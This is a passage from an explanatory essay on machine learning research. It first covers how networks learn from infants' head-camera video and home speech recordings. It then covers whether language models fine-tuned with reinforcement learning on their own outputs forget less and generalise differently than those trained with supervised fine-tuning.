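The researchers tried to recreate this variety by sorting the children's images of each toy into a similar set and a diverse set. With 25 images per toy, networks trained on the diverse set reached about 52% accuracy and those trained on the similar set about 32%. Mixtures did better than either set alone. With 100 or 200 images per toy, a mixture of three quarters similar images and one quarter diverse ones worked as well as the children's own data. With 25 or 50 images, no mixture worked as well, so the children's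 data must have another useful property that the sorting missed.

A learner can benefit from handling an object even if nobody names it. If it is still holding the same object a moment later, two quite different images must show one thing. Sanyal, Michelson and colleagues (2023), in *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play*, used this idea to train networks without labels, by means of a *contrastive* loss. For two paired images i and j, the loss is

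−log [ exp(z_i · z_j / τ) / Σ exp(z_i · z_k / τ) ]

where z is the network's representation of an image, the sum runs over all the other images k in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates near images from distant ones. Training therefore pulls the representations of paired images together and pushes the rest away.

The videos showed people turning toys and household objects in their hands. The usual method pairs two altered copies of a single frame, for instance with different cropping and colours. A simple classifier trained on the resulting representations sorted new objects into 12 categories with 46.5% accuracy. Pairing different frames from the same video raised this to 73.8%, about the same as training with category labels throughout. Frames two thirds of a second apart worked about as well as frames ten seconds apart, so even a slight turn of the object was enough.

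### Where toddlers look

Pairing images by time produces a wrong pair whenever the learner has switched to another object between the two images. If each look lasts 5 seconds, two views 1.5 seconds apart show different objects 30% of the time. If each look lasts 2.5 seconds, they show different objects 60% of the time.

In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024), Yu, Aubret and colleagues tested whether toddlers' gaze supplies good training pairs. They used head-camera video of 38 toddlers and their caregivers playing with 24 toys. From each frame, they cut a patch 14° wide around the point of gaze. For comparison, they also cut patches from the centre of the frame, which follow the head but not the eyes, and from random positions. Networks started from random weights and learned to give similar representations to patches close in time. The table gives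 the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on those representations.

| Position of the patch | Toddlers' video | Adults' video |
|---|---|---|
| Point of gaze | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Centre of the frame | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| Random | 73.6% | 74.2% |

Head direction accounts for about 10 of the 13 points that toddlers' gaze gained over random patches, and eye movements account for the rest. Random patches also do badly partly because they jump from frame to frame, which breaks the link between neighbouring moments. Patch size mattered too. Training on the toddlers' whole frames, without eye tracking, gave 78.4%, perhaps because whole frames contained more background.

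The table shows little difference between toddlers and adults, but when Yu and colleagues trained a separate network on each person's recording, toddlers' recordings gave better results on average. Toddlers also looked longer at a time at objects they were holding. Accuracy was closely related to the length of each look and only weakly to the total time spent looking at objects. Toddlers' video worked best when the network linked views up to 1.5 seconds apart, whereas for adults' video longer gaps only lowered accuracy.

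These are correlations, so they do not prove that longer looks caused the improvement. The test also used the same 24 toys as training, so it measured recognition of familiar objects in other people's recordings. That is an easier kind of generalisation than recognising an unfamiliar cup.

### The same few cups

Infants learn to recognise unfamiliar cups even though they have usually seen very few. The psychologist Carolyn Mervis conducted a diary study of her son, whose experience of ducks came mostly from a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser.

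In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in head-camera images from 87 mealtimes of 14 infants, aged 7 to 11 months. For eight categories, including cups, spoons and chairs, they counted how often each individual object appeared. On average, the most common object made up 48% of a child's experience of its category, and the three most common made up 78%. Images of the same object were often very alike but sometimes very different, because a cup, for example, can be upright, upside down or half hidden. Ramirez and colleagues call this mixture "lumpy".

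Conventional advice in machine learning is to spread a fixed number of training images over many different objects. Researchers compared small "lumpy" and "uniform" training sets with the same total number of images, built from pictures of animal faces and of three-dimensional models. The lumpy sets had many views of a few individuals and few views of the others, while the uniform sets spread the images evenly. Three kinds of network, all trained from scratch, recognised new individuals better after lumpy training.

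The gain was small, but it appeared with every network on both collections, and the total amount of data can't explain it. The lumpy sets had both unequal frequencies and more views of the same object, so either might be responsible. Ramirez and colleagues also point out that no experiment has yet tested whether lumpy experience helps infants themselves.

Infants tend to see one object for a long stretch before moving on, which is the opposite of random shuffling. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) compared the images from an infant's play with a sequence chosen by an "omniscient" teaching program. Both contained long runs of the same toy, and a learner given such runs converged much faster than one given random examples. This is evidence about learning speed under favourable conditions, since a parent, unlike the program, cannot see the internal state of the learner. Long runs can also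 cause forgetting when the next toy arrives.

### From faces to hands

What infants see changes as their bodies develop. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes a 2016 study by Fausey and colleagues, who collected 143 hours of head-camera video and found that the view shifts from faces to hands as infants get older. According to *Infant egocentric scene statistics*, the scenes infants see are simplest in the first year, with few edges and a narrow range of brightness and colour, and become more complex in the second. Growing up therefore provides a kind of curriculum without anyone ranking the examples by difficulty.

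*Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (Sheybani et al., 2023) tested whether this curriculum helps a network. The researchers divided head-camera video by the infants' age and trained networks on it in stages, without labels. One sequence ran from the youngest group to the oldest, and others reversed or disrupted that order. After each stage, the researchers tested the networks on recognising objects and actions in head-camera and ordinary video (Indiana University, *ModelVsBaby*).

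Training first on video from the youngest infants gave the best results, which Sheybani and colleagues attribute to what those infants see being simple and slow to change. A baby who cannot yet crawl or reach well has a view that changes gradually, so neighbouring frames usually show the same thing.

In one test, finding a video of the same action, networks scored 14.9% after a first stage of training on the youngest infants' video, 10.1% after starting with the oldest infants' video, and 11.7% after starting in random order. An untrained network also scored 10.1%. At that point the networks had trained on different video, so these scores reflect selection more than order. The youngest infants' video is evidently a good starting point, but the benefit of later moving to faster, busier scenes is less clear.

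A child's eyes develop too. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) imitated this by changing the videos from grey to coloured or from blurred to sharp during training, or by keeping their frames in natural order. All three made object recognition more robust. The videos were centred on objects and did not come from infants, so the benefit of poor early vision may not depend on what infants choose to look at.

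### A thousand days of speech

Children have less control over what they hear than over what they see, but they still affect what they hear by where they go and whom they stay near. In *The Richness of Experience* (*Science*, November 2026), Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues used recordings from Princeton University's First 1,000 Days project to model how eight children learned words at home. Cameras and microphones ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and recorded between 1,900 and 6,600 hours of speech near each child.

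The researchers trained a separate model on each child's recordings. Every model began with random weights and had no speech sounds or words built in. One part learned to divide speech into 20-millisecond units, and another learned to predict the next unit. The researchers counted a word as learned once the model had predicted it with high confidence 15 times in speech it had not yet trained on.

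Training followed the order of the recordings, one day at a time. At the end of each day, the model replayed speech from earlier days, with recent days more likely to come up. Without replay, training failed, even though one child's recordings contained about 10 million words a year. The model still struggled with five exposures a day and needed about 25 to 30. Developers of language models also use replay, but mainly to protect abilities a model already has.

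With enough replay, the model for a child the researchers call Coral learned to distinguish 38 of 39 English speech sounds by about 15 months. By 24 months it had learned nearly all of the 649 words on a standard checklist. With 30% of the daily speech it learned only 80 of them, and with 10% it learned none.

The models also followed the pace of their own children closely, reaching vocabulary milestones within 22 days of them on average. But much of this agreement comes from fitting. The number of training steps is

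steps = hours of speech × exposures per day × updates per hour

and the researchers set the updates per hour so that each model would reach about 100,000 steps at the age when its child understood 50 words. With 25 exposures a day, a child who got there after 1,000 hours of speech has a model with 4 updates per hour. A child who got there after 500 hours has one with 8. Fast learners therefore have fast models by design. The researchers also chose the number of exposures and the timing of the learning rate to fit each child, so the result doesn't show that recordings alone can predict how quickly a child will learn.

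The same formula makes the replay result harder to interpret. If updates per hour stay fixed, going from 25 exposures to one also cuts the number of updates by a factor of 25. The experiment is good evidence that the models needed repetition, but not that the repetition had to come at the end of the day or favour recent speech.

Raviv and colleagues also simplified the sound by transcribing the recordings and having a program read the transcripts aloud in clear female voices, which removed noise and interruptions. The models learned words only as patterns of sound, whereas parents used the checklist to report which words their child understood. A model can predict the end of "spoon" from its beginning without linking the word to the object. Learning that link requires vision as well. *EgoBabyVLM* describes a 2024 model that learned some of these links from 61 hours of a single child's video,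 though researchers still question how robust such learning is.

### Data that the learner did not choose

All the networks trained on children's recordings learned passively, like the kitten in the basket. A child's movements selected their data, and nothing the networks learned could affect which data came next. Their results show that a child's body and attention produce useful training data, and that a learner other than the child can use it.

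The apparent conflict with the tandem effect probably comes from the difference in tasks. The passive Atari agents had to choose actions, whereas a network that names toys never has to act on its mistakes.

The recordings can't show what children gain from choosing what to look at. A child can look again at whatever is still confusing, but a network trained on the video gets that second look whether or not it has already learned what the first one showed. The toddlers in Yu and colleagues' study had at least a year of visual experience, while the networks started with none, so the views that suited the toddlers may not have been best for the networks.

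Oppenheimer describes a study in which Chen Yu and colleagues tracked the gaze of parents and toddlers reading a picture book together. The toddlers' own pointing did more than their parents' to organise attention and reduce uncertainty about what a word meant, and toddlers learned words more efficiently when they took the lead. However, toddlers may point at pictures that already interest them or that they partly understand, which would help them learn the words even without pointing.

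Researchers can control how a simulated body moves. A simulated agent that looks at an object from several sides before turning to the next one learns to recognise objects better, in both new and familiar surroundings. This seems to be partly because it learns fewer features of the background. But its movements imitate the way toddlers play, so this again tests the effect of a pattern of views rather than the benefit of the agent choosing its own. Jiang and colleagues' grid experiment came closer to testing that benefit, because its agents chose where to go based on what they had already tried, but their world contained no images.

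Raviv and colleagues suggest that their future work could use an agent that acts in its environment. Chen Yu is helping to set up a network of homes, cafes and care residences where researchers will record how robots and people adapt to each other. One aim is to find out whether the way toddlers gather experience can help robots learn.

Robots could also repeat Held and Hein's experiment with a control that was not possible with kittens. One robot would move its own camera, and two others would learn from its video. One of those two would also receive a record of the movements. If it did better than the robot with only the video, the difference would come from knowing which movement produced each view. If the robot that moved its own camera did better than both, that would be evidence that choosing the movements also helps.

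## Do language models generalise differently when trained on their own outputs?

In *supervised fine-tuning*, which is behaviour cloning applied to text, a language model trains on a fixed set of off-policy answers from people or another model. In reinforcement learning, it trains on-policy, on answers it writes itself. A program scores these answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

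For questions with a checkable answer, the score is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and weights each of them by its *advantage*:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If two of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a weight, called its advantage, of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

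### How far a model moves

Researchers often measure how much fine-tuning has changed a model by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between its answers before and after. For two probability distributions P and Q over answers y,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The unit is the *nat*, which goes with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and swapping them usually changes it:

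- KL(tuned‖base) is large when the tuned model often gives answers that the base model rarely gave.
- KL(base‖tuned) is large when the tuned model has almost stopped giving answers that the base model often gave.

Suppose a base model answers a question with A 70% of the time, B 29% and C 1%, and only B and C are correct. One way to improve the model is to sample its answers, discard the wrong ones and train on the rest. B's share rises to 0.29/0.30, or 96.7%, and C's to 3.3%. Both answers are now 1/0.30 times as likely, so KL(tuned‖base) is ln(1/0.30), or 1.20 nats. This is the smallest KL divergence from the base that a model can have if it always answers correctly.

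The model can also be trained to copy a teacher that always answers C. The tuned model is again always right, but KL(tuned‖base) is ln(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats, almost four times the earlier value.

The reverse divergence, KL(base‖tuned), is infinite for both models because A's probability has fallen to zero. If training stops at 99% accuracy instead, it is 2.62 nats for the reweighted model and 4.59 nats for the copy, assuming the copy splits its remaining 1% of probability equally between A and B.

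### Less forgetting with reinforcement learning

In *RL's Razor* (September 2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal proposed that this difference in distance explains why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. They then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

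Dozens of models were trained with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, using varied settings. The comparison used each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left earlier abilities nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores only by losing earlier abilities, most severely in mathematics.

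To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a small network that could classify photographs of clothing and tell odd digits from even ones. Any digit with the right parity counted as correct, so the digit task had many perfect solutions. They fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks, KL(base‖tuned), measured only on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

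The digit task was simple enough for Shenfeld and colleagues to calculate which correct labels were closest to the base model's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on fixed answers therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting, provided the answers are close to what the model would have said.

In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, the current model writes the answers it is trained on and is penalised for wrong ones. Either difference could matter here, and a comparison of four methods on the chemistry task separated their effects.

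| | Answers from the current model | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Training uses correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting |
| Training also uses wrong answers | GRPO: little forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

Only the source of the answers made a clear difference.

### How fresh the answers must be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, first released in October 2025, with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. The table shows results for the 8-billion-weight Llama model. Gains are in percentage points on the training task, and losses are the average drop on other tasks, so a negative loss is an improvement.

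| Training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. Removing the penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

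The researchers then varied how recently the model had written its training answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the initial model's correct answers still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of every epoch, it matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning and showed little or no forgetting. Refreshing the data once per epoch is also much more efficient than sampling new answers for every update.

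*RL's Razor* does not easily explain the failure with the initial model's answers. Training on a model's own correct answers is the reweighting from the A, B and C example, so its target is the closest model that is always right. Yet the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training this way on general knowledge. Its KL(base‖tuned) was 39, compared with 4 after GRPO, so it had moved far past that target. One possible reason is that it learned the exact wording of the saved answers instead of the right proportions, since it trained twice on at most five per question.

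Distance from the base model also predicted forgetting less well than in the earlier study. Across models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL(base‖tuned) and the loss of other abilities. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models that had moved almost equally far by a different measure of distance. The one that learned from a teacher's corrections to its own text kept 95% of its earlier performance, compared with 83% for the one trained on fixed answers.

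Training a model on answers it didn't write may do harm because some of their tokens conflict with its predictions. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found many tokens in supervised data where the model gave high probability to one continuation but the answer contained another. Leaving those tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting. A model's own samples seldom contain such tokens, because it rarely generates tokens to which it assigns very low probability. Correct answers from other sources can also be written in an unfamiliar style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) found that, in a simplified classifier, fitting the style of correct answers was enough to shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

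### Is it really the learning rate?

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in the source of the answers, the kind of feedback and often the learning rate. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (September 2026), Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar separated these factors using *distillation*, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for every next token. Either model can write the text on which their probabilities are compared, so the researchers could change only which model wrote it.

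They trained students with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, and varied the direction of the KL divergence in the loss. KL(teacher‖student) penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write, while KL(student‖teacher) penalises it for writing things the teacher would not.

In the main comparison, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001. At 0.00005 it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model had written the training text. Across a range of learning rates on arithmetic puzzles, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less in nearly every matched comparison. With KL(teacher‖student), the low learning rate prevented most of the forgetting without reducing accuracy on the new task.

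Joshi, Srebro and Malach showed in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) that the same applies to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They repeated the experiment in which the Llama model had lost 38.5 points after training on general knowledge. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain and caused essentially no forgetting. On a tool-use task, the model trained with gentler settings gained 1.03 points less in new ability but kept 9.27 points more of its old ability.

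Chen and colleagues had also tried training on the initial model's answers with a lower learning rate. This reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same accuracy on the new task. Joshi and colleagues may have done better because their smaller batches allowed more updates.

On-policy training kept an advantage on one of three tasks in a comparison between supervised fine-tuning and *self-distillation*. In self-distillation, the model writes an answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model, which also gets the correct demonstration, acts as the teacher. With forgetting limited to 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on questions from the American bar examination, and supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3. The two were about equal on science and tool use. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, although it too could cause severe forgetting at high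 ones.

### Can the results be reconciled?

Most of the conflict can be explained by what each method trains the model towards. Reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward trains it towards a reweighted version of its own answers, which is close to the original model. Distillation trains it towards the teacher, and having the student write its own text only changes the situations in which it is corrected. So there is no strong reason to expect on-policy distillation to preserve old abilities as reinforcement learning does.

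Rewards may also limit how much training changes the model. Once all of a model's sampled answers to a question are correct, GRPO's advantages are zero and that question stops changing the weights. Supervised fine-tuning keeps moving the model towards its fixed answers for as long as training lasts. This difference would make reinforcement learning less sensitive to a high learning rate, though none of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

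The choice of learning rate does not fully explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate for both methods and still found a large gap. But they tried no rate below 0.00001 for supervised fine-tuning of language models, and lower rates might have done better. On the evidence so far, reinforcement learning on a model's own answers limits forgetting under a wide range of settings. Careful supervised fine-tuning can often do as well, and some early comparisons exaggerated the difference by using settings that were too aggressive.

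Replay can help when training at a low learning rate would take too long. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), very small models learned English and then Spanish. With replay, they could learn Spanish at a high learning rate and still forget little English.

### Harder problems and borrowed habits

In the distillation study by Piskorz and colleagues, the source of the training text affected generalisation more than forgetting. Students were trained on arithmetic puzzles with three numbers and tested on puzzles with four. Students trained on text they had generated themselves did 10–15% better, with either direction of KL divergence. This resembles the benefit of DAgger, where learners get corrections in situations their own mistakes lead to.

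The advantage did not reliably last. When the researchers trained the students further with reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, the best final results came from students trained on the teacher's text, even though some of them had started with almost no correct answers.

Students can also pick up habits that have nothing to do with the task. In another test, the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Nearly all the students switched to Spanish, except those trained on their own text with KL(student‖teacher), which mostly kept answering in English. The teacher probably still assigned a high probability to English when a text had begun in English, so this loss did little to push the students towards Spanish.

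Training with rewards may help models combine familiar parts in new ways. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) found that supervised models overfitted to frequent combinations in the training data, while models trained with GRPO did better on unseen combinations.

### What a model never writes

A model that learns from its own answers can't be rewarded for an answer it never gives. The agent that gave up the better of two options had the same problem. Suppose C were the only correct answer in the earlier example. If the model had a 1% probability of answering C, then C would be missing from 92% of groups of eight samples. If the probability were one in 10,000, C would be missing from 99.9% of them. All the advantages in such a group are zero, so the hardest questions contribute almost nothing to training, even though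 the model has the most to learn from them.

Researchers look for this limit with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k for large k roughly measures how many problems the model can solve at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that base models could already produce the reasoning found in models trained from them by reinforcement learning, and that training often narrowed the range of reasoning a model could produce.

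Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same in five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 on mathematics problems by 0.5 points. They then ran three rounds of a different procedure. In each round, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find the edge of the model's ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that edge, and continued with reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. The procedure also chose the practice problems by difficulty, so the teacher's solutions may not account for the whole gain. But the result shows that a small amount of off-policy data can give a model something new for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

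Pass@256 can overstate a base model's ability. Two of the three test sets came from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Uniformly random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on about 23% of problems. Some of the base models' successes after many attempts may therefore involve no sound reasoning. Cai and colleagues note that studies which also assess the reasoning are more favourable to reinforcement learning, and that long, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve.

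*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a base model's text has to change to reproduce the gain from reinforcement learning. Training had raised the pass@1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. The researchers had the base model generate text, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4% of tokens but raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain alone.

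These substitutions don't show that the base model already had the ability, because the trained model had to supply the right token at the right point, and a few good choices can redirect a whole solution. The base model improved much less when the researchers made it use its own most likely token at the same points.

Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills became good at each one but usually failed on problems that combined them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had already trained on some two-part examples. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though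 it knew the individual skills. Yuan and colleagues, working in a different setting, found that reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

In these experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at tasks they could already sometimes do, though some models also extended a skill well beyond the examples they first learned it from. Most of the models had 14 billion weights or fewer, so the results don't show the limits of much larger models or longer training.

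### Fewer ways to be right

Training a model on its own answers can also make it stop producing some correct ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a base model used an average of 15.6 different openings in 16 answers to the same problem, while the trained model used 3.2. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a single run in which reinforcement learning raised the share of problems a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved in one attempt (pass@1) by 2.1 points, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7% to 63.3%.

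The A, B and C example shows how this can happen without any penalty on C. The theory in *RL's Razor* assumes that each update fits the reweighted answers exactly or almost exactly, which would triple C's share, but real updates take small steps. Suppose the model has one adjustable number for each answer and follows the average gradient of the reward. B comes up 29 times as often as C, so its number initially rises 29 times as fast. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, C's probability has fallen from 1% to 0.23%, although C is correct. If C disappears, KL(tuned‖base) rises only from its minimum of 1.20 nats to 1.24, so staying close to the base model does little to preserve a rare answer.

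Some of the lost variety is avoidable. Zhang and colleagues combined the trained model with a second model, taking the second model's tokens only where the two disagreed, which was 4% of the time. The combined system solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Because both models must run for every token, this is more useful as a diagnosis than as a practical method. The loss function also matters. In the distillation study, students trained with KL(teacher‖student) gained more from repeated attempts than those trained with KL(student‖teacher), even when their pass@1 was the same.

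Repeated training on generated text can reduce variety even without rewards. Suppose a base model gives answer A 70% of the time, B 29% and C 1%. In each round, the model writes 100 answers, and its next version reproduces their proportions exactly. There is a 37% chance that C is missing from the first 100, and an answer that disappears can't return. Eventually one answer always takes over, which is A in 70% of runs, B in 29% and C in 1%. Researchers call this kind of decline *model collapse*. A real model rarely loses an answer so completely, because its weights are shared between many answers, but it also tends to lose variety.

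Discarding wrong answers in each round would remove A, but C would still disappear in about 97% of runs. Mixing the original data into every round would keep bringing C back. In *Retaining by Doing*, models that wrote new answers every epoch trained on their own text for several rounds with little forgetting. But that study measured accuracy, which can stay high while a model loses all but one way of reaching the right answer.
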